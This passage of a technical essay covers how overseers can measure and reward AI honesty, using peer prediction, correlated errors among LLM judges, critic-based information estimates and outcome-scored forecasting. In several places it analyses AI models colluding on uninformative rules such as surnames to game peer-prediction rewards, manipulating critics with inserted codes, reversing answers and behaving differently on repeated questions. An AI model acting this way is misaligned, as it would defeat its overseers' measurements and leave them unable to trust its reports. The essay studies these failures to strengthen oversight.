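This is consistent with the theorem that no equilibrium is more rewarding than honesty, because the theorem allows an AI's report to depend only on its own answer to the question, and the surname rule uses something else. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this gap in the case of students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length and formatting. If all the graders go by length, they agree perfectly with little effort. Gao and colleagues proved that no method based only on the graders' reports can guarantee that honest grading is the most rewarding equilibrium, unless its designer knows the relevant statistics beforehand.

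AI systems could collude like this without agreeing to. Training that rewards a high score could produce such a rule, much as training on majority votes led a model to give the same answer to almost every problem. Peer prediction at least prevents the same-answer failure, because if the target always gives the same answer, the expert can predict it without help and the source gets no reward.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, claim a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is a model's best policy whatever the others do. Several models judge whether an answer is correct. For each pair of judges, the method takes a batch of answers and counts how often both said "correct" (a), both said "incorrect" (d), and each of the two ways they disagreed (b and c). It calculates

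ad − bc

for two separate batches, and the reward is the product of the two results. A judge that always says "correct" earns nothing, because two of the counts are then zero. Chen and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy by over 10% compared with existing methods on several benchmarks.

This guarantee also assumes that a judge's report depends only on its own opinion of the answer. Suppose each batch has ten answers, about half of them correct, and the judges are right 80% of the time with independent mistakes. The expected reward per pair is about 66, but it rises to about 506 if the judges all base their reports on surnames instead. The analysis of training also keeps each model close to a reference policy, such as an honest one, so it doesn't show that models that start out colluding would become honest.

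Zhang and colleagues note that the usual guarantees concern average scores and can fail when a developer's reward isn't proportional to the score. In the example where 90% of designs are safe, the answer "unsafe" can earn 0.565 bits and the answer "safe" at most 0.083. An AI rewarded only for scoring above 0.5 should therefore call every deck unsafe. Qiu and colleagues trained their model on which answers scored highest and lowest, so their theorem doesn't strictly apply to that training.

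### How often models make the same mistakes

Even without collusion, peer prediction overrates models that share mistakes, and language models share many.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

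Part of this may be due to the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. That is still a problem for peer prediction, because a tempting wrong option makes the models' answers depend on each other just as shared training data does.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

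where chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that models give to each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability. The overseer needs true answers to calculate it, because chance agreement depends on accuracy.

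Similarity also biased the models when they acted as judges. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the two models' real accuracies were 41% and 51%. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts the wrong answers it shares with them.

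Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. To express how much evidence a panel provides, they used an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and every judge counts fully. These are the results on 400 pairs of responses:

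| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

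Three leading models from three companies thus provided less independent evidence than two independent judges would. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Yet their majority vote was the most accurate in the table, so an overseer shouldn't choose a panel for its diversity alone.

Errors this correlated are enough to break the limit that peer prediction relies on, which is that a judge's average score should not exceed the information its choice carries about the correct one. Suppose two judges are each right 92% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.56, and each response is the better one half the time. Each judge's choice then carries 0.598 bits about the correct one. If the errors were independent, an ideal expert would give each judge an average score of 0.397, which is below the limit. With the measured correlation, the average score is about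 0.654, which overstates how informative the judges are.

Wrong reference labels could account for some of the correlation. If all three models are right and the label is wrong, they appear to have made the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the result for the small models. But judges that disagree with only 8% of the labels are more sensitive to this problem, because a few wrong labels could make up a large share of their apparent errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a different task, rough numerical estimation. Different models' errors had a correlation of about 0.59, and removing questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%.

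Several other panels have shown the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models answered correctly.

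*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. However, forecasts are a special case, because if two ideal forecasters both give an event a 50% probability, chance decides the outcome and their errors are identical.

A panel can still be better than a single model that checks itself. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 candidate answers that one strong model gave to each problem. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, choosing by agreement among different models gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the strong model's own most common answer and 30.0% for a single model acting as verifier. The other models evidently added useful information, but the errors they shared still limited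 the panel's accuracy.

### Adding a few trusted answers

Asking models to think harder about a shared mistake may do little. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on the hardest benchmark, 79% were. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, which gave them no new information about the medical facts, changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved documents with evidence against the answer did give them new information, and changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers but only 3% to 6% of the right ones.

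Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. Trusted answers can also change the participants' incentives. In the essay example, a teaching assistant could grade a random selection of essays. A student who expects such a check does better by reading the essay, even if every other student judges by length.

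Once trusted grades are available, peer prediction may not be needed. Gao and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that rewards students for matching the assistant's grade on the essays the assistant checks and gives a fixed reward for the rest. Under this rule, honest grading can be a student's best policy whatever the others do. The researchers also proved that the rule needs fewer checks to do this than any suitable peer prediction method they knew of needs to make honest grading the most rewarding equilibrium. The rule requires that the assistant's grades be informative about the essays and that students can't tell in advance which essays the assistant will check.

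## Can information be measured from a model's reports alone?

Peer prediction relies on the probabilities that an expert model assigns to other models' answers, and not every company lets outsiders read those probabilities. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) proposes a method that needs only ordinary replies. An AI *critic* reads two responses and judges whether they come from the same source.

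Suppose two AIs each summarise the same 1,000 news articles. The overseer shows the critic some real pairs, in which both summaries are of one article, and some shuffled pairs, in which they are of different articles. If the critic recognises 90% of the real pairs and 80% of the shuffled ones, the estimate of information is

true positive rate + true negative rate − 1 = 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7

A critic that can't tell the pairs apart scores 0 on average, even if it calls every pair real (1 + 0 − 1). Computing this score doesn't require anyone to supply a correct summary.

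The quantity behind this estimate is a variant of mutual information based on *total variation distance*:

½ Σ |P(a, b) − P(a) P(b)|

Here P(a, b) is how often responses a and b occur together for the same source, and P(a) P(b) is how often they would if they were unrelated. Robertson (2025) notes in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* that the best possible critic reaches this value and any other critic falls below it, so a poor critic underestimates the information. If two AIs each judge 80% of decks correctly and their mistakes are independent, the best critic calls a pair real when the answers agree. It correctly identifies 68% of real pairs and 50% of shuffled ones, which gives a score of 0.18, compared with a maximum of 0.5 for two yes-or-no answers.

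### Testing the critic

Robertson and Koyejo used ten datasets: two of translations, seven of summaries and one of peer reviews of machine learning papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses under about 30 instructions per dataset. Some instructions were to work accurately, or to write in an unusual style such as poetry. Others were to distort the source or make as little effort as possible.

GPT-4o-mini was also the critic. For comparison, it judged which of two responses was better, with or without access to the source text. The researchers also estimated mutual information in bits from the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B assigned to the responses.

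They then checked whether pairs of accurate responses scored higher than pairs in which one response was distorted or lazy. On the translations and summaries, the critic's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The judge with the source text got between 0.65 and 0.74 and beat the critic only on literary translations. On peer reviews, the critic got 0.54 and the judge 0.48.

Averaging scores over many texts makes each set of instructions easier to judge. In the later paper, Robertson used such averages, computed from a third of the possible comparisons, to separate accurate instructions from distorting or lazy ones. The AUROC was 0.967 for medical summaries and 0.938 for literary translations, but only 0.646 for peer reviews.

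To see whether manipulation would fool the critic, Robertson and Koyejo altered the surface of summaries of Reddit stories. They changed the case of every fifth character, standardised the format and added tags, padded the text with X's, or inserted short codes derived from the source. These are the AUROC values:

| Alteration | Critic | Estimate in bits | Judge with source | Judge without source |
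|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.689 | 0.655 | – |
| Letter case | 0.707 | 0.618 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Format and tags | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Padding | 0.759 | 0.614 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Inserted codes | 0.714 | 0.552 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

The critic held up best, but the judge without the source had little room to get worse, because its ratings of good and bad responses differed by only 0.05 standard deviations even on the unaltered summaries. The judge with the source fell towards chance under two of the four alterations.

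All four alterations also raised the critic's raw scores, by 0.03 to 0.11, and the inserted codes raised them most. A code derived from the source can give two summaries something in common without informing the reader. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test an AI that deliberately maximises this overlap, for example by packing a summary with as many details from the article as possible, useful or not.

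A broader comparison, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested judges and information measures on peer review, summarisation and question answering. AI judges agreed best with human ratings but were easier to manipulate. The most robust measure overall was a new one that compared texts statement by statement. Several of the researchers had helped invent earlier measures of this kind, so replication by others would be useful.

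### How much information a sample can certify

Robertson and Koyejo preferred total variation to Shannon's measure, the mutual information in bits used so far, because of a limit on what a sample can establish. Suppose an overseer wants a guaranteed minimum. The method must take N pairs of responses and return a number that is no higher than the true mutual information 99% of the time, whatever the responses are like. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that with 50 pairs or more, at least 96% of the time, any such method returns at most

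2 ln N + 5

This figure is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The ceiling is 27 bits for 1,000 pairs and 47 bits for a million. Doubling the sample raises the ceiling by only two bits, so certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion pairs.

Information is hard to measure from reports alone because a sample doesn't show how many possibilities it missed. For example, 1,000 articles might be drawn at random, each with a summary that identifies it exactly. If the articles come from a stock of 100 million, there is only a 0.5% chance that any article appears twice, so the sample would look much the same as one from a stock of 10³⁰. Identifying an article takes 27 bits in the smaller stock and 100 bits in the larger one. A method that must be right in both cases can't establish more than 27 bits.

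This limit matters for long texts, which could share hundreds of bits, but hardly matters for a deck report of "safe" or "unsafe", which can carry at most one. McAllester and Stratos also proposed the kind of estimate in bits that appears in the table above. That estimate can exceed the limit, but it is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true value.

In their Theorem 3.3, Robertson and Koyejo extended the argument to a family of measures that includes total variation. For Shannon's measure, the ceiling is log₂ M bits, and for total variation it is

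1 − 1/M

where M = 2kN² and k sets how confident the result is. With 100 pairs and k = 100, M is two million. The ceiling is then 21 bits for Shannon's measure and 0.9999995 for total variation, which can never exceed 1 anyway. With a fixed critic, modest samples are also fairly precise. If the critic in the news example had judged 400 real and 400 shuffled pairs, its score of 0.7 would have a 95% margin of about 0.05.

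Total variation has this advantage because it barely rises with extra shared information once nearly every pair is easy to match. If two AIs always identify the source exactly, the score is 0.99 with 100 equally likely sources and 0.999999 with a million, while mutual information rises from 6.6 to 19.9 bits. Two summaries that share one unusual name could therefore score about as high as two that share every important fact.

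The theorem also concerns the best possible estimate under worst-case conditions. It doesn't establish that an AI critic will resist manipulation. The direct evidence for such resistance is the test on Reddit summaries.

### Rewards that are right on average

A training reward only needs to be right on average, so it doesn't have to be a guaranteed minimum. It can be too high on one batch of questions and too low on the next, and an AI that maximises its average reward will still gain nothing by scrambling its answers. Statisticians call an estimate that is right on average *unbiased*, but Shannon's measure of information has no unbiased estimate from any fixed number of samples.

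Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, asked which other measures do. They counted as a mutual information any measure that is zero for unrelated reports and never rises when either reporter scrambles its answers. With three or fewer pairs of reports, they proved, the only such measure with an unbiased estimate is the one that always equals zero. With four or five pairs of yes-or-no answers, there is just one, apart from rescaling:

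(P(yes, yes) P(no, no) − P(yes, no) P(no, yes))²

The reason is that the average of any score computed from k pairs is a sum of terms that each multiply at most k probabilities. For yes-or-no answers, any such sum that meets the two conditions must contain the square above, whose terms each multiply four probabilities. The reward that Chen and colleagues built from two batches of ad − bc counts estimates this square.

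The overseer needs more pairs when there are more possible answers. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that if both AIs choose among n answers, the overseer needs 2n pairs, or ten for ratings from one to five stars. If one AI gives stars and the other says yes or no, no fixed number of pairs is enough to reward the AI that gives stars, because its average reward has to be zero. Free text allows so many answers that someone would first have to sort them into a few types.

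These limits apply when the overseer fixes the number of samples in advance. Aznag and colleagues found a measure that can be estimated without bias from fewer than three pairs on average when the number is allowed to vary.

### Running one model many times

In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson (2026) also lets the number of samples vary, but uses only one model. The overseer picks a task at random, runs the model on it and keeps the answer. The overseer then reruns the model on the same task until it gives that answer again, counting the runs as t, and next runs it on freshly chosen tasks until one produces the same answer, counting those runs as u. If answers depend on the task, a match usually comes sooner on the same task than on fresh ones.

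The score is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(u − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t − 1))

where a bracket counts as zero if the first run already matched. If t is 1 and u is 4, the score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. When an answer has probability p on each run, the matching bracket averages −ln p. The average score is therefore exactly the mutual information between the task and the answer, in nats.

In Robertson's example, each task is to report which side of a fair coin is up, and the model has a 10% chance of error on each run. If the kept answer is right, later runs on the same task match it 90% of the time and runs on fresh tasks match it 50% of the time, so the score averages log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits. If the kept answer is wrong, only 10% of runs on the same task match it, and the score averages log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives 0.531 bits. The homeowner who trusted an AI at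 90% had the same gains and losses, but calculating them required knowing whether the deck was safe, while the overseer here never looks at the coin.

Comparing two runs directly would give a lower figure, because each can be wrong independently of the other. They disagree 18% of the time and share only 0.320 bits, so this comparison would miss about 40% of the information that each answer carries about the coin.

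This method takes a lot of computation. Each score in this example takes five runs on average, and a single score is very noisy, so estimating the 0.531 bits to within 0.05 would take about 4,000 scores, or 20,000 runs. With m possible answers, a score takes up to 1 + 2m runs on average.

Two long texts almost never match word for word, so a critic has to decide which answers count as the same. Its decisions must be consistent, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Suppose each answer contains a correct report of the coin and a randomly chosen greeting. A critic that ignores the greeting finds matches sooner without losing any information about the coin. If it treats all answers as the same, however, all the information is lost and the score is zero. Robertson proved that honest reporting combined with the best critic gives the highest average score.

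The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way on every run and keeps no memory between runs. A model that changed its answers when it detected a repeated question would invalidate the calculation. Robertson verified the main theorems in Lean but reports no experiments.

### The drawing and the deck

The coin is both the task and the fact that the overseer cares about. With a deck, the task is a drawing, and the fact is whether the deck will hold thirty guests. The score measures what the answers reveal about the drawing. Here is how several AIs would do when half of all designs are safe and half specify a dark stain that has nothing to do with safety:

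| How the AI answers | Information about the drawing, bits | Information about safety, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right on 80% of designs, with the same mistakes on every run | 1 | 0.278 |
| Right 80% of the time, with new random mistakes on every run | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Goes by the colour of the stain | 1 | 0 |
| Always says "safe" | 0 | 0 |

An AI scores the full bit if it always gives the same answer to the same drawing and calls half of the drawings safe. Of two equally accurate AIs, the one that makes the same mistakes each time scores higher.

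A low score is still useful. If the AI knows about a particular deck only through its drawing, the data processing inequality implies that

I(S; answer) ≤ I(drawing; answer)

If the score is close to zero, an overseer can conclude without testing any decks that the answers contain almost no information about which decks are safe. If the score is one bit, the answers could contain anywhere from zero to one bit of that information.

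The same gap between source and fact shows up in the experiments with the critic. These are Robertson and Koyejo's average scores for different kinds of response, with the judge's for comparison. The two scales differ, so only scores in the same column are comparable:

| Response | Critic | Judge with source |
|---|---|---|
| News summary, accurate | 0.702 | 0.876 |
| News summary, facts altered | 0.371 | 0.324 |
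| News summary, hints of conspiracy added | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| News summary, written by a person | 0.636 | 0.234 |
| Peer review, accurate | 0.901 | 0.698 |
| Peer review, experimental results altered | 0.893 | 0.565 |
| Peer review, minimal effort | 0.894 | 0.539 |

The critic easily caught altered facts in news summaries and, unlike the judge, didn't rank invented conspiracies far above the summaries people had written. But it gave peer reviews with altered results almost the same score as accurate ones, presumably because the altered reviews still clearly described the same paper. The judge, which could read the paper, told the two apart. Robertson and Koyejo caution that their score measures information shared with peers, "not correctness", and recommend using it alongside expert judgement.

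### When a model reverses its answers

The always-wrong AI in the table of decks gets a perfect score, and a better information measure wouldn't change that. As Kong points out, processing the answers can't raise the measure, and both swapping the answers and reversing the swap count as processing, so the swap must leave the measure unchanged.

A fixed critic can detect some swaps because the overseer has built an assumption about meaning into it. In another of Robertson's examples, two models correctly report a fair coin. The critic has a rule for which pairs of answers match, and the score is

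1 + ½ (share of same-task pairs that match − share of unrelated pairs that match)

With the rule "the answers agree", all same-task pairs match and half of the unrelated pairs do, so the score is 5/4. If one model then swaps its answers, no same-task pair matches and the score falls to 3/4. But if the critic can change its rule to suit the new answers, it will switch to "the answers differ", and the score returns to 5/4.

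The fixed scoring rule penalises a model for swapping its answers only because the other model still reports honestly. If both models swapped, they would agree again and score 5/4 under the original rule. The repeated-run method compares a model only with itself, so a model that always swaps its answers matches its earlier answers as often as it would without swapping.

An AI critic that reads ordinary English also makes assumptions about what words mean, which may help it notice altered facts. Xu and colleagues include a test that depends on such assumptions. They reverse a review's verdict while keeping its structure and vocabulary, and expect a good measure to score the reversed review lower. If every review were reversed this way, the mutual information could stay the same, so a measure that still gave lower scores would have to rely on what verdicts normally mean.

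### When information about the source is enough

For summaries and translations, the source text is the world state. Someone who asks for a summary of an article wants to know what the article says, so it makes sense to measure how much the summary reveals about the article. This measure can still reward trivial details or miss a reversed meaning, but an overseer can check a sample of summaries against the text.

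Peer review is different because an editor wants to know whether a paper's results are right, and the paper alone may not be enough to tell. A review can match the paper closely and still repeat its errors. The same applies to medical advice based on a patient's notes, or to a forecast based on news reports.

If a homeowner asks an AI to summarise a building inspector's report, a critic can help check whether the summary reflects that report. If the inspector misread the beams, an accurate summary will repeat the mistake and still score well.

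## Does waiting for forecasts to resolve supply the missing truth?

When an AI makes a forecast, nobody knows whether it is right, but people can often find out later. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as "time creates free supervision". For example, an overseer can't look up in March whether a new bridge will open by June, but they can check in July.

Rewarding an AI for real outcomes also gives it less reason to become an evaluation simulator. If the reward depends on whether the bridge opens, the AI gains nothing extra by predicting the overseer's opinion of the bridge.

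### Scoring a probability

For a single forecast of p, the Brier score is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the AI gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better for the logarithmic score and worse for the Brier score. If the AI gives the bridge a 70% chance of opening on time and it does, the Brier score is 0.09 and the logarithmic score is log₂ 0.7 = −0.515. If it opens late, the scores are 0.49 and log₂ 0.3 = −1.74.

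Both are *strictly proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. A forecaster that believes 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Counting how often forecasts fall on the correct side of 50% isn't strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

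The logarithmic score has a direct link to mutual information. A forecaster is *calibrated* if 70% of the events it gives 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Write Y for the outcome and F for the forecast. Always forecasting the base rate has an average logarithmic score of −H(Y), and a calibrated forecaster averages −H(Y|F). The forecaster's average gain over the base rate is therefore

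H(Y) − H(Y|F) = I(Y;F)

So an overseer who waits for the outcomes can use a calibrated forecaster's scores to measure how informative it is. If the forecaster isn't calibrated, its gain is lower than the mutual information.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score in a similar way. Group the forecasts by the probability given. Let wₖ be the share of forecasts in group k, fₖ the probability given, oₖ the proportion of those events that happened, and b the overall base rate. Then

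Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three terms measure miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. (Murphy called it resolution, but forecasters also say a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known.) Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

Suppose 30% of events happen. A careful reader of the news can sort them into a likely group, which makes up 40% of the total and in which 60% happen, and an unlikely group in which 10% happen. Here are four forecasters:

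| Forecasts for the likely and unlikely groups | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Average gain over base rate, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 60% and 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.212 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.186 | 0.032 |
| 10% and 60% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.40 | −0.698 |

The last three forecasts all carry 0.212 bits about the events, because each gives the two groups different numbers. With enough resolved forecasts, an overseer could learn to read the bottom forecaster's "10%" as 60% and recover all its information about the events.

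A Brier score means little without the uncertainty term, which is the score for always forecasting the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions, with no other information. On events after the models' training cutoffs, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. By Murphy's formula, the Claude models' discrimination exceeded their miscalibration by only 0.024 to 0.033.

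Brier scores also give little credit for skill on rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test in which half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. Perfect foresight about the 5% events lowers the Brier score on them by 0.0475. Improving from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% events lowers the score on those by about twice as much, even though the forecasts are still imperfect. Measured in bits, the two gains are nearly equal. Perfect foresight about the 5% events provides 0.286 bits per question, and the improvement on the 50% events provides about 0.312 if the forecasts are calibrated and split evenly between 82% and 18%.

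Outcomes can also be recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues cite mistaken or controversial resolutions on Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events, and error rates of 1–5% when an AI search tool resolves questions. In a simple model where 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, they show that a forecaster can improve its logarithmic score by never giving a probability below 9% or above 91%, even when it is nearly certain.

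### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,000 regularly updated questions, none of which has a known answer when forecasters submit. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and others follow templates, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date.

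The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best one, from the start-up Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, a first for any AI. Tests for a difference between superforecasters and the leading systems gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either.

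The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AIs with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

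Another objection is that the forecasts may add little to the market price, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters and which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

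The market price here serves as the overseer's judgement J, and a forecast that copies it adds nothing for someone who has already seen the market. A forecast can score worse than the price and still contain information the price lacks, so these scores don't prove that the AIs add nothing.

Trading profits are more direct evidence of added information, since a gambler who knows only what the odds already reflect can't expect to profit. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the start-up FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That gain could be luck, though, because the news rarely covers people who bet $35 and lose it.

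AIs have also started to win open tournaments. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AIs, but projected that AIs would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Even so, AI forecasts in 2026 clearly contain a lot of information about events that resolve within months.

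### Training on what happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 110,000 questions. They gave it news headlines with each question and rewarded forecasts that had low Brier scores when compared with the actual outcomes. When they combined seven of the model's forecasts per question, its Brier score on new questions was 0.193, not significantly different from that of OpenAI's o1. It was better calibrated than o1: the probabilities it gave differed from how often the events happened by about 4 percentage points on average. A simple betting rule would have earned $127 with its forecasts and $92 with o1's.

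Outcomes are a noisy reward. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% scores better than the honest 70% whenever the event happens, which it usually does. The honest forecast scores better only on average, because the 90% forecast has a much larger squared error when the event doesn't happen (0.81 compared with 0.49). Training therefore needs many questions for the reward to favor honest forecasts over overconfident ones.

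*FutureWorld* (2026) points out that the 14-billion-parameter model worked from a fixed set of headlines, so training couldn't teach it what to look for. It instead describes a system in which AIs search the web for evidence about upcoming events and learn from the results as they arrive. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model also learned to search, training on 2,113 Polymarket questions and being tested on 265 that resolved later. The researchers hid market prices during training, so the model could earn its reward only through research and what it already knew.

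Using the market price as the reward would bring back the problem with evaluators. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only to match the market will struggle to surpass it, and recommends using both the price and the outcome as rewards.

### Answers that leak

Developers train on 110,000 outcomes without waiting years by using events that have already happened. They ask the AI to forecast as of a past date, a method called *backtesting*. This works only if the AI doesn't know what happened after that date.

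Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Paleka's team points out that an AI that knows it is getting this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have resolved yet. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who knew the date by which they had resolved.

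Questions written from later news articles have a related weakness. Newspapers report what happened, so a question based on an article can hint at its own answer. Nobody in October 2024 would have asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit. To measure how much such questions reveal, Paleka and co-authors trained a small 2021 language model on one news-based set without giving it any articles. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it reached only 55% and 59% respectively, where guessing gives 50%.

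Search engines also leak information from later years, because it affects how they rank pages even when every page is correctly dated. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although few people outside the field cared about it until the pandemic.

A model may also remember the outcome rather than forecast it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) discusses models that read central bank statements from 2021 to forecast inflation. A model trained on later commentary has already read that inflation rose, so it doesn't need to infer it. One test gives the model only a date and asks about the outcome; good answers suggest that it remembers. Developers publish cutoff dates for their models' knowledge, but these are unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues suggest treating the release date as the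 safe limit instead.

A small leak is enough to mislead. In the test by Li and colleagues, a forecaster that gave the base rate every time, but remembered the outcome of one question in nine, would have improved on the base rate by 0.024. That is as much as the weakest Claude model achieved. (The researchers used events after the training cutoffs to prevent this.)

Training also leaks information between questions. A model trained on the result of an election will do well on a later training question about who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the model has then always been trained on events up to just before each question, so training covers only short-range forecasts.

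Developers can avoid all of these leaks by using questions about the real future. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained a model only on questions that resolved after training had finished, so the outcomes could not be used as rewards. Instead, another AI graded the model's work against a rubric, which meant the reward again depended on an evaluator's judgement.

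### How long the evidence takes

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a new model forecasts better than an old one. Both answer the same questions, and the new model's Brier score is lower by 0.01 on average. If the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a 95% confidence interval excludes zero when the number of independent questions reaches

n = (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 384

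A test with 384 questions would detect a real improvement of 0.01 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 785 questions.

Questions are rarely independent, because one election or pandemic can affect hundreds of them. By the same formula used for the effective number of judges, if the differences between the two models have an average correlation of only 0.01 across questions, 384 questions count as about 80 independent ones. Adding more questions with the same correlation can never raise the effective number above 100. The overseer needs events from other periods, which means waiting longer.

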